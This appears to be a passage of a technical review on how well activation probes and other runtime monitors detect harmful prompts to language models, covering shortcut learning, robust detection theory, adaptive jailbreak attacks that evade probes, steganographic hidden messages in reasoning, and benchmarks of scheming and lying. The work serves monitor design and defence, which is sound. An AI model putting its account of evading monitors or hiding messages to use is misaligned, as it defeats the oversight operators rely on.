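The first probe follows format almost perfectly. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups. Formality doesn't explain it either, since rewriting chat messages in an academic tone had almost no effect. Choosing another layer would not have helped. From layer 8 to the last, the probe misclassified at least 94% of the rewritten chats, while its accuracy on the original groups stayed close to 100%.

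Training on all four groups removed most of the error, but the probe may not have learned to detect evaluation itself. The conversational evaluation prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, MuTual, and the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts. The probe could have learned to recognise MuTual instead, because pairing removes only the differences that the builder thought to match.

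### A different benign set

The benign data matter as much as the harmful data. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) built a detector that needs almost no training. It applies the model's final output step to the hidden states of a middle layer to get next-token probabilities, then computes the entropy (spread) of these probabilities at each position in the prompt. Its score is the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

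They tested it on three sets of harmful prompts, first against everyday requests and the harmless part of a jailbreak collection, and then against the benign prompts from JailbreakBench. These benign prompts deal with sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste.

| Model | Average AUROC, first two benign sets | Average AUROC, JailbreakBench benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
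| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the sensitive prompts and the harmful ones, and conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. But overlap alone would lower AUROC only to 0.5. Below that, the detector ranks benign prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones, so some other difference, possibly prompt length, must be reversing the ranking. The researchers leave a comparison with length and vocabulary to future work.

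For Llama and one of the harmful sets, AUROC was only 0.09. Negating the score would give 0.91, and an AUROC that far from 0.5 requires a total variation of at least 0.58. A builder who computed a divergence separately for each benign set would therefore find good separation every time and would not notice that the direction had reversed.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Holding out an entire source reveals this kind of failure before deployment. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text. After merging two similar datasets, he trained linear probes on all but one of the resulting 17, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. He compared the results with ordinary cross-validation, in which the training and test data both include prompts from every source.

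| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models look equally good under cross-validation but differ by up to nine points on unfamiliar sources. Part of the drop from cross-validation to unfamiliar sources may be an artefact, because the right-hand column pools scores from 17 separately trained probes whose scales may not match. But accuracy on single datasets fell too. On four of the six datasets with an official test set, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 17 to 25 percentage points.

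Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only benign prompts, so a probe can predict the label for those prompts by recognising the dataset. A linear classifier identified the source dataset from Llama's last-layer hidden states 89% of the time. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the source, but average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a source evidently also carry some information about harm. Six other standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, didn't close the gap either.

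The best token to read also depended on the dataset. At Llama's last layer, a probe on the final token of the whole formatted prompt detected 65% of HarmBench, compared with 43% for a probe on the last token of the user's message. On LLMail, a set of prompt injections hidden in emails, the first probe detected 29% and the second 71%.

### Why a simpler rule can transfer better

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared two ways to turn a layer's hidden states into a score. One fits a logistic regression to them. The other projects them onto the line between the average benign and the average harmful state. In both cases, a logistic regression then combines the scores from all layers. The table gives the average AUROC over nine models, first with all seven safety benchmarks in the training data and then with the test benchmark left out.

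| Method | Familiar benchmarks | Unfamiliar benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, logistic regression | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| All layers, class means | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| All layers, logistic regression | 0.954 | 0.889 |

The single layer chosen by validation AUROC fell furthest, although that selection method had worked well when the data stayed the same. The class means were 0.043 behind the optimised boundaries before the data changed and level with them afterwards.

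Sim and Park also measured the distance between the classes, in standard deviations, at the later layers. On the three hardest benchmarks, the class means kept 92% of their training separation, a variant that compares distances to the two means kept 95%, and the optimised boundaries kept 31%. These percentages exaggerate the practical difference, because the boundaries started with a larger separation. They fell from 2.80 to 0.85 on the unfamiliar benchmarks, while the class means fell from 1.06 to 0.95. Some of the boundaries' fall is ordinary overfitting, because the 2.80 was measured on the data used to fit them. That part would also have occurred on fresh prompts from the training benchmarks.

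The two-coordinate example shows how a cruder probe can make fewer errors when the data change. An optimised probe divides the difference between the means by the variance, so it gives a large weight to any coordinate that reliably separates the training classes, even if the difference is small. The format coordinate differs by only 1, but it has so little noise that its weight is 50 times that of content. A class-mean probe uses the differences themselves as weights, 2 for content and 1 for format. Its training error is 11%, far worse than the optimised probe's. When format stops predicting harm, the class-mean probe's error rises only to 17%, while the optimised probe's rises to 50%.

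The class-mean probe's protection depends on scale. If the format coordinate differed by 20 between the classes, with a standard deviation of 2, it would separate them as well as before, but the class-mean probe would give it ten times the weight of content and fail as badly as the optimised probe. In the experiment, class means did better than the optimised boundaries on ToxicChat (AUROC 0.877 against 0.799) but worse on DoNotAnswer (0.868 against 0.933).

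### A bound on the error on new data

A general inequality relates the error on new data, ε_T, to the error on the training data, ε_S:

ε_T ≤ ε_S + δ + TV(S, T)

Here δ is the share of training inputs that would have a different label in the new setting, and TV(S, T) is the total variation distance between the distributions of training and new inputs, with both classes pooled. The bound holds because replacing the old labels with the new ones changes whether the probe is correct on at most a share δ of training inputs, so its error rises by at most δ. Under the new labels, the inputs the probe gets wrong form an event, and by the definition of TV, the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most TV(S, T), so moving to the new inputs raises the error by at most that much more.

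Berisha and colleagues prove a version with 2√D̃ in place of TV, where D̃ is their spanning-tree divergence, here between old and new data. Since TV is never larger than √D̃, their bound is looser, but a builder can estimate its last term without labels for the new data. The bound quickly becomes too loose to use as the two samples separate. If 490 of the tree's 1,000 lines join an old example to a new one, the samples are almost perfectly mixed, yet the term is already 0.28. With 400 lines it is 0.89. Hidden states from different datasets are much easier to tell apart than that, as Fomin's 89% shows, so for them the bound usually places no limit on the error.

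It is mainly useful for showing that a good representation should separate benign from harmful cases and also look the same in old and new data. Berisha and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing features, which minimises the estimated overlap between the training classes plus 2√D̃ between the training data and unlabelled new data. The rule is appealing because an operator has plenty of unlabelled traffic.

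It would choose the wrong coordinate in the earlier example, where format separates the training classes almost perfectly. Half of all prompts are bare instructions both in a balanced training set and in use, so the distribution of the format coordinate doesn't change and D̃ is zero. The error comes entirely from δ, which is 0.5 because a bare instruction in use has an even chance of being benign. The builder can't detect this from any amount of unlabelled traffic and needs labelled examples from more than one source.

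### Scoring by the worst source

With several benign and several harmful sources, a builder can score each representation by its worst result:

score = lowest detection rate on any harmful source, at a threshold where no benign source exceeds the false-alarm limit

The false-alarm rate on a mixture of sources is a weighted average of the rates on each, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Likewise, the detection rate can't fall below the lowest detection rate on any source. Apart from sampling error, this score therefore holds for every mixture of the sources, which is useful because the mix of traffic changes all the time. It may not hold for sources outside the list, such as a new attack invented to evade the monitor.

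The probe and threshold have to be the same for all sources. If the builder fitted a new rule to each pair, the reversal in the entropy study would go unnoticed. To estimate performance on unfamiliar data, the builder should also leave each source out of training before testing on it. For Fomin's two token positions, the worse of the HarmBench and LLMail results is 43% at the last token of the user's message and 29% at the final token. The user-message token is therefore the better choice, although a builder who tested only on HarmBench would have picked the final token.

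Such weaknesses don't show up in averages. Fomin reports an average accuracy of 81.8% for the Llama probe, but on unfamiliar benign datasets, at one fixed threshold, its false-alarm rate ranged from 0.4% on a set of general instructions to 17.4% on office emails. The emails would determine the threshold, though an operator whose users never paste in emails could reasonably leave that source out. The list of sources should also include very long prompts, given how Kramár and colleagues' probes behaved on them.

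At least one benign source should consist of matched hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that share the topic and wording of the harmful ones. Examples are Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts, the safe questions in XSTest, and the harmless halves of Hua and colleagues' prompt pairs.

Judging a representation by its lowest score across sources has two problems. First, a small source can score lowest by chance. With 400 prompts, as in HarmBench, a detection rate near 43% has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the lowest of 17 noisy estimates tends to be too low. Second, some labels are questionable. One JailbreakBench prompt labelled benign asks for an email that gets a user to reveal login credentials. Many operators would want an alarm for that, so a representation shouldn't be rejected because a probe raised one. The builder should read the failures on the worst source before rejecting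 any representation.

### Detectors that need only benign data

Another way to handle changing attacks is to model only P0 and flag anything unusual. The standard method fits a Gaussian to benign hidden states and flags a state if its Mahalanobis distance from the benign mean is large.

A detector trained only on benign states can't pick up a quirk of the harmful training set, but it also can't use the likelihood ratio. Flagging the states with the lowest benign density p0 is the best rule only if harmful states are spread evenly over the whole space. If they differ from benign states in one particular direction, variation in the other directions hides most of the difference. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance of a benign state from the benign mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A harmful shift of 2 standard deviations along one direction adds only 4. At a 1%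 false-alarm rate, the detector would catch 1.1% of such cases, compared with 37% for a linear probe along that direction. To catch half of them, it would need a shift of about 14.5 standard deviations.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, report much better results with a more elaborate method. They represent each text by vectors from three text-embedding models and measure where it lies relative to its nearest neighbours in a collection of safe prompts. They then compute the alarm score with a density model fitted to safe text. They trained the detector on about 40,000 ordinary instructions and no harmful examples. On six collections of toxic text, one version of the detector had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.99.

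The comparison has the same flaw as the format example. The safe test prompts came from the instruction datasets used in training, while the toxic texts came from other sources, such as social media posts. A detector that merely recognised social media posts would also score well, and the experiment included no harmless posts to rule this out. The results were far worse where harmful text resembled ordinary requests. AUROC was 0.58 or 0.68 on the harmful questions in XSTest, depending on the version, and 0.61 or 0.73 on BeaverTails. To catch 95% of the harmful XSTest questions, the detector had to flag more than 80% of safe prompts. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues more generally that a runtime monitor should catch the system's errors, which are not the same as unfamiliar inputs.

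Benign-only detectors are more useful when added to a trained monitor. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduced the MOOD benchmark to test this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They fine-tuned language models as safety classifiers on data that left out seven kinds of failure, among them jailbreaks, scheming and insecure code. They then added either a Mahalanobis distance computed from the classifier's last layer or perplexity, which measures how badly a model of safe conversations predicts the text. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations.

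| Monitor | Detection, average of seven failures | Jailbreaks | Scheming | Insecure code | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 45.7% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 47.7% | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 51.4% | 0.6% | 97.8% |

The classifier detected 90.8% of failures of the kinds it had seen in training, but its detection rate fell by more than half on new kinds. Adding the other detectors recovered a modest part of this loss. In another family of models, the best combination of classifier and added detectors at 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a classifier alone with about 20 times as many parameters. Neither added detector helped much with insecure code or with assistants that lied about missing tools. Perplexity is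 an average over the whole conversation, so it has the same dilution problem as mean pooling.

The Mahalanobis distance raised detection by six points, but it also flagged almost every harmless conversation in Swahili (last column), because the safe training data contained none. If 1% of a service's benign traffic were in Swahili, its overall false-alarm rate would double from 1% to 2%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian reduced the Swahili false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% and left average detection at 44.8%. This is an easy fix for an operator who notices the problem, but 7.6% is still far above the limit, and each new kind of harmless traffic may need its own examples added to the data.

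The obvious alternative is to train on broader data. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six of the seven failures and tested them on the seventh. To separate the effect of variety from that of resemblance between failures, they compared each classifier with the combined alarms of classifiers trained on only one of the six failures each. Variety helped considerably with scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most of the others.

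## Separability against an adversary

An attacker who adapts to the monitor can produce data unlike any source on the builder's list. Detection theory handles this by replacing the single distribution P1 with the set 𝒫1 of all distributions the attacker can produce while still achieving the harmful aim. A layer that separates ordinary harmful prompts from benign ones very well may still be a poor choice, because some member of 𝒫1 may lie close to P0.

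### The closest attack sets the limit

The earlier bound, TPR ≤ FPR + TV(P0, P), holds for every distribution P in 𝒫1. The attacker can choose the P closest to P0, so

guaranteed balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · (smallest TV(P0, P) for any P in 𝒫1)

The monitor can reach this limit if 𝒫1 is convex, meaning that it contains every random mixture of its members. Under technical conditions, a minimax theorem then guarantees that one of the best rules against the closest member does at least as well against every other member.

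An attacker can evade a monitor by mixing attacks that are each detectable alone, as in an example adapted from Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2013), *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements*. Suppose a binary signal is positive in half of benign cases, a third of cases under one attack and two thirds under another. Each attack has a total variation distance of 1/6 from benign cases, so a rule fitted to either one reaches a balanced accuracy of 58%. If the attacker picks one of the two with equal probability each time, the signal is positive half the time, just as in benign cases, and no rule based on it does better than guessing. A builder who tested each attack with its own rule would miss this weakness.

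The limit therefore has to include mixtures, even if the attacker's basic techniques don't form a convex set. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) shows generally that, for any mixture of benign distributions and any mixture of harmful ones, the worst-case error is at least ½(1 − TV), where TV is measured between the two mixtures. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) credits Charles Kraft and Lucien Le Cam with the matching result that, under a mild condition, a test better than guessing exists only if the two sets of mixtures are separated by a positive TV.

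### Least favourable distributions

Benign traffic is also uncertain, so the builder may need a set 𝒫0 as well. The minimax robust test is the rule with the smallest worst-case error over both sets. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) explain in *Minimax Robust Detection* that finding this test usually requires finding a least favourable pair, the Q0 in 𝒫0 and Q1 in 𝒫1 that are hardest to tell apart. The robust test is then the likelihood-ratio test between Q0 and Q1.

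In the best case, one pair of distributions minimises every f-divergence at once, so the same attack is worst under TV, KL divergence and the Bhattacharyya distance. The pair is then least favourable at every threshold and for any number of observations. Such a pair exists if an attacker can replace a fixed share of the data. It generally doesn't exist if 𝒫1 contains every distribution within a given KL divergence of a known one, and the worst attack then depends on the threshold.

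Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, solved the replacement case. In the earlier three-value example, suppose the attacker can replace 20% of harmful observations with any value. The attacker lowers TV most by always choosing A, the most benign-looking value. This changes the probabilities of A, B and C among harmful observations from 30%, 40% and 30% to 44%, 32% and 24%, and TV falls from 0.60 to 0.46.

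With one observation, the robust test still ranks C above B above A. The two tests can disagree when the monitor adds up log likelihood ratios over several observations. An A adds −1.10 to the total under the original test but only −0.72 under the robust one, because the attacker may have planted it. A case with one C and four As scores −0.99 under the original test, which suggests that it is benign, but +0.32 under the robust test, which suggests harm. Huber's test is a clipped likelihood-ratio test, which limits how much any single observation can count.

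If outliers can replace a share ε of both benign and harmful data, the two classes become indistinguishable once some distribution is at least (1 − ε)p0 and at least (1 − ε)p1 everywhere. The larger of p0 and p1 integrates to 1 + TV, so this happens when

ε ≥ TV / (1 + TV)

For a TV of 0.60, the breaking point is 37.5%. The formula also reproduces an example from Fauß and colleagues, in which two Gaussians with means of −2 and 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 4 break down at about 28%. A representation with a higher TV always has a higher breaking point, so ranking representations by breaking point gives the same order as ranking them by TV.

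The worst outliers in that example lie within the normal range of the data and resemble the opposite class, so a detector that flags unusual hidden states would be unlikely to flag them. Enlarging the sets for safety also makes the robust test discard evidence that is useful when nobody is attacking.

### Two layers that change places

An attacker may also alter every harmful case slightly. Suppose benign scores follow N(0,1) at two layers, X and Y, and harmful scores have the same standard deviation but average 4 at X and 2.5 at Y. An attacker who still wants a useful answer can lower each harmful score by up to 3.5 at X but only 0.5 at Y.

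| | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the classes | 4 | 2.5 |
| Largest shift by the attacker | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance left | 0.5 | 2 |
| Equal-prior error, no attack | 2% | 11% |
| Equal-prior error, under attack | 40% | 16% |
| Detection at 1% false alarms, no attack | 95% | 57% |
| Detection at 1% false alarms, under attack | 3% | 37% |

Every measure computed from the original P0 and P1 ranks layer X above layer Y, but a monitor that has to withstand the attack should read layer Y. The useful quantity is the separation that remains after the successful evasion that takes the least effort.

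Suppose the monitor flags scores above some threshold. The attacker's best response is to lower every harmful score by the full amount, which turns N(4,1) into N(0.5,1) at layer X. The best threshold is then 0.25, halfway between the two means. Neither the attacker nor the builder can gain by changing strategy from there, so N(0.5,1) is the least favourable distribution and 40% is the lowest error the monitor can guarantee. A builder who kept the original threshold of 2 would miss 93% of attacked cases.

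*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) derives the lowest error any classifier can achieve when an adversary can move each example, including benign ones, a limited distance. For Gaussian data under such limits, a linear classifier remains optimal.

The limit on how far an attacker can move the hidden state may not depend on standard deviations. In the earlier example with a content coordinate and a format coordinate, the classes differ by 2 units in content, with a standard deviation of 1, and by 1 unit in format, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Using both coordinates, the classes are 10.2 standard deviations apart. An attacker who can move the hidden state by one unit in any direction can reduce this to about 1.8, mostly by removing the difference in format. A direction with little variance can therefore contribute a great deal to a KL divergence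 even when a small movement is enough to remove the difference along it.

Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, propose measuring separability by a "security margin", the largest average change an attacker can make per observation while a defender can still drive both error rates to zero by collecting more observations. They prove that this margin equals the earth mover distance, the least average movement that turns one distribution into the other. They assume that the defender uses only how often each value occurs, not the order of the values.

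For coin flips, the security margin is the difference between the two coins' probabilities of heads. It is 0.1 both for coins with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 and for coins with probabilities of 0 and 0.1, although D(P1‖P0) is 0.02 nats for the first pair and infinite for the second. Random noise is much less damaging than a deliberate change of the same size. If one coin is fair and the other favours heads, reversing the fair coin's results at random leaves it fair, so the two remain distinguishable. Testing a layer with random noise therefore doesn't measure its resistance to attack.

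A builder can't compute how much separation remains under attack without knowing what attackers can do. Testing finds only some members of 𝒫1, so the lowest detection rate in a test is, apart from sampling error, an upper bound on the detection rate the monitor can guarantee. The test also has to include attacks aimed at each candidate layer, since attacks designed to evade a monitor on one layer may barely change the representations at another.

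### Robust Stein exponents

With repeated observations, an attacker can adapt each one to what came before. Brandão and colleagues prove that this doesn't help the attacker in the long run. If benign and harmful observations can each come from any member of a closed convex set, and the number of possible values is finite, the exponent for misses at a fixed false-alarm rate is

the smallest D(P‖Q) for any P in 𝒫0 and Q in 𝒫1

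whenever that minimum is finite. (The Stein exponents printed by Fauß and colleagues reverse the two directions.) Let P\* and Q\* be the closest pair. The ratio P\*/Q\* averages at most 1 under every attack in 𝒫1, whatever the attacker has seen so far, so the product of n such ratios also averages at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the product can exceed exp(n(D − ε)) with a probability of at most exp(−n(D − ε)), where D is the smallest divergence. The monitor passes a case only if the product is that large, so the miss rate falls at the required speed.

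*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) determines when the exponent falls to zero for edited text. The test is between human writing and the output of a known language model. Each token has probability ε of coming instead from an arbitrary distribution, which may depend on all the earlier text. The boundary depends on D0, the logarithm of the largest ratio, over all tokens and contexts, of a token's probability under the model to its probability in human writing. D0 is calculated for the kind of human writer that makes this maximum smallest.

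If ε is at least 1 − exp(−D0), the exponent is zero, and the two worst-case error rates add up to at least 100% however long the text is. This is because (1 − ε)p1 is then at most p0 for every token, so edits can fill in the difference and reproduce human text exactly. If ε is smaller, the exponent is positive, and a collection of clipped likelihood-ratio tests drives both errors toward zero as the text gets longer. The proof assumes that each token depends on a limited number of previous ones, and that human and machine text can contain the same tokens in any given context.

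The same calculation can be used to choose a representation. The three-value example and Representation B, the binary signal that is wrong 20% of the time, both have a TV of 0.60 and have almost equal Stein exponents, but their highest likelihood ratios are 30 and 4, respectively. The table gives the exponent for misses, in nats, when an attacker can replace a share of the harmful observations.

| Share replaced | Three-value example | Representation B |
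|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 97% | 0 | 0 |

Representation B is slightly better without an attack but clearly worse with one. Its exponent reaches zero at 75%, compared with 96.7% for the three-value example. A rare but strongly incriminating value helps here because the attacker can't remove it from the unedited observations.

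Li and colleagues also tested clipping on seven existing detectors that combine token scores. A few tokens with extremely low scores can cancel the evidence from all the others, so clipping sets a minimum score. When human passages replaced 20% of the machine-written text, clipping raised average detection for all seven detectors at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Binoculars gained 27 percentage points when the replaced passages were chosen at random places in the text. Gains were smaller and less consistent on a benchmark with more varied edits.

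A mean-pooled probe also averages token scores, so a floor might help it too, but these experiments didn't include probes. The theory fits hidden states less well than it fits text, because attention lets one edited token change the hidden states of every later token. An attacker who controls 20% of the tokens may therefore affect nearly all of the observations.

### Hidden messages

Steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text, is the same problem from the attacker's side. Under the classical definition, text with a hidden message should be statistically indistinguishable from benign text. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) attributes this definition to Christian Cachin and others. Cachin measures the difference between the two distributions by KL divergence, and calls a scheme ε-secure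 if D(P0‖P1) is at most ε and perfectly secure if it is zero.

For independent messages, ε is therefore an upper limit on the monitor's Stein exponent. It also limits detection from a single message, because TV is at most √(ε/2). If ε is 0.0002 nats, the detection rate for a single message can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most one percentage point. If the monitor's scores were Gaussian, it would need about 54,000 messages to get both error rates down to 1%.

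The definition requires a known P0. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out that nobody knows which samples of a language model's written reasoning are free of hidden content, so collecting a benign reference set would require already knowing how to detect it. They instead look for the effects of hidden content, which is useful only if it helps the agent that can decode it. They measure how much a text improves the decisions of that agent, the "receiver", and how much it improves those of a similarly capable "sentinel" that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements.

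Suppose a reasoning trace raises the receiver's success on a coding task from 50% to 80% and the sentinel's from 50% to 55%. The gap between their gains is 25 percentage points, even if the trace looks ordinary. In controlled experiments, this gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the capability of the monitor. The method depends on having a suitable sentinel and a task for which the hidden content matters.

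### Measured detection under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards, including two linear probes, against attackers who knew which safeguard they faced. The main target was Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of a collection of general instructions.

| | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
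|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful and benign prompts | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, two harmless collections | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 89 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Adaptively attacked prompts blocked | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Benign prompts from the same benchmark blocked | 26% | 7% |

The early-layer probe separated two harmless collections of prompts better than it separated harmful prompts from benign ones, so it mainly detected topic. The middle-layer probe did detect harm in plain prompts, but its AUROC of 0.933 did not predict how it would perform against attackers, who succeeded 73% of the time with it and 74% without any safeguard.

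Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques for Gemini don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that attacks can evade defences that read a model's internal states if they are optimised against those defences.

At least one result is more encouraging. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a probe in an image generator stayed robust under adaptive attacks and the rate of inappropriate images remained low. The experiment limited how large the attackers' changes could be, so it resembles layer Y, where enough separation remains under attacks within the limit. It doesn't show how robust the probe would be to larger changes.

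### Attackers without access to the probe

Most users of a commercial service can't inspect its probes, which in theory could protect the monitor well. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, a change in a random direction typically moves a linear probe's score by only 1/64 of the length of the change, so an attacker who didn't know the probe's direction would hardly affect the score by chance.

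Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that real attacks don't change hidden states at random. They ran the middle-layer probe on 800 attacked prompts, 700 of which came from attacks on other safeguards or on the unprotected model. The probe blocked 30 of the 800, or about 4%, and flagged benign prompts from the same benchmark about seven times as often. The 700 prompts are not independent tests, because the attacks on the safeguards started from prompts that already worked on the unprotected model.

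On Llama-2, a model with stronger safety training, the same type of probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. The higher count therefore overstates how much protection the probe added. A builder who tests secrecy as a defence should count only attacks that work without the monitor.

An attacker also does not need complete knowledge of benign traffic. Barni and Tondi prove that the security margin is the same when the attacker and defender know the benign source only through a shared sample, provided the sample grows with the number of observations.

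### Monitors with different errors

An attacker who evades one monitor may still trigger another. Suppose a monitor reads layers X and Y together, with independent noise in each. If one change to the prompt produces the largest shift at both layers, the distances left after the attack are 0.5 and 2, which combine to 2.06. The error is 15%, barely better than the 16% from reading layer Y alone. If the attacker has to choose between the two shifts, the better choice is to attack layer X, which leaves a combined distance of 2.55 and an error of 10%.

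These figures assume that the builder chooses the layer weights with the attack in mind. Weights fitted to ordinary data favour layer X, because it separates the classes better there. With those weights, an attacker who can shift both layers at once reduces the distance to 1.48 and raises the error to 23%, even if the monitor uses the best threshold. The monitor then performs worse than one that reads layer Y alone.

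Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked combinations of safeguards directly. For comparison, they predicted each combination's result by counting the harmful requests that had got past every one of its safeguards individually. The table gives the attackers' success rates.

| Combination | Predicted | Measured | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
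| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The guard model, a separate language model that reads the prompt and the reply, provided nearly all the protection of the full set. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. Combining safeguards also added false refusals. All seven together refused 83% of the benchmark's benign prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from their separate refusals.

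A monitor that uses different information can evidently help a great deal, but how much it helps also depends on the attack. A second kind of attack, using a thirtieth of the search effort, got past the guard model 19% of the time instead of 3%. Cunningham and colleagues measured the low correlation between probe and classifier scores on a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, so it can't establish how the pair would perform against an attacker who had adapted to both.

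### Evidence from many attempts

If any separation remains after the attack, an operator can accumulate it over independent requests. Reducing both error rates to 1% takes 87 requests at layer X, where the attacker leaves a distance of 0.5, and six at layer Y.

Failed attempts may be more revealing than successful ones. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the two kinds of attack used a median of 720 and 24 candidate prompts per harmful request. Suppose an attacker must try 24 prompts on the operator's service, and the monitor flags 10% of attack prompts and 1% of benign ones. If alarms are independent, a rule that investigates accounts with at least two alarms in 24 requests catches 71% of attackers and 2.4% of benign users. The operator loses this evidence if attackers develop their prompts on another model or spread them over many accounts.

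Checking an account after every request raises the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test, because each check is another chance to be wrong. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, avoid this with e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the benign hypothesis is true. For a benign account, a suitable running product of e-values has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however often the operator checks. Their tests allow the benign and harmful hypotheses to each be a set of distributions, and allow a fixed share of the data to be arbitrarily corrupted.

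None of this helps if no distance is left. The middle-layer probe flagged none of the 300 adaptively attacked prompts. If those were independent tests, its true detection rate could be at most about 1%, the same as the intended false-alarm rate. Counting its alarms over a longer period would then give an operator no reason to suspect the attacker.

### What the harmful aim requires

The set 𝒫1 contains only attacks that still work. To give detailed help with a dangerous request, the model has to process the request well enough to answer it, so its hidden states can't be completely arbitrary. In principle, a monitor should therefore have something to detect.

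The guard model's results support this. It blocked 786 of the 800 attacked prompts on Vicuna, while at most 26% of the benchmark's benign prompts went unanswered with it in place. Its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by at least 72 percentage points, so TV between those benign and attacked prompts must be at least about 0.7. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, so the full hidden states must be at least as separable as the prompts. The middle-layer probe failed on the same prompts because it couldn't use that separation.

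A builder should therefore look for the class of probes whose best single rule keeps the most separation under attack. Unrestricted total variation distance is as uninformative here as it was for ordinary data. A nonlinear probe or one trained on attacked prompts might do better, but attackers can adapt to these too.

For 48 of 100 harmful requests to Llama-2, the search found no prompt that got past the middle-layer probe. The model's own resistance could explain these failures, since attackers had succeeded with only one of the 48 requests when there was no safeguard. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the probe blocked a route to a harmful answer, so it isn't direct evidence that harmful aims constrain attackers.

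Attackers don't need to disguise some harmful requests, because legitimate users send the same ones. A security engineer and a criminal can send identical requests to find a flaw in a program, and the model computes the same hidden states for both. If every harmful request were like this, and each were as common among harmful requests as among benign ones, TV would be zero at every layer. To tell harmful requests from benign ones, the operator would need information from outside the request, such as who owns the program.
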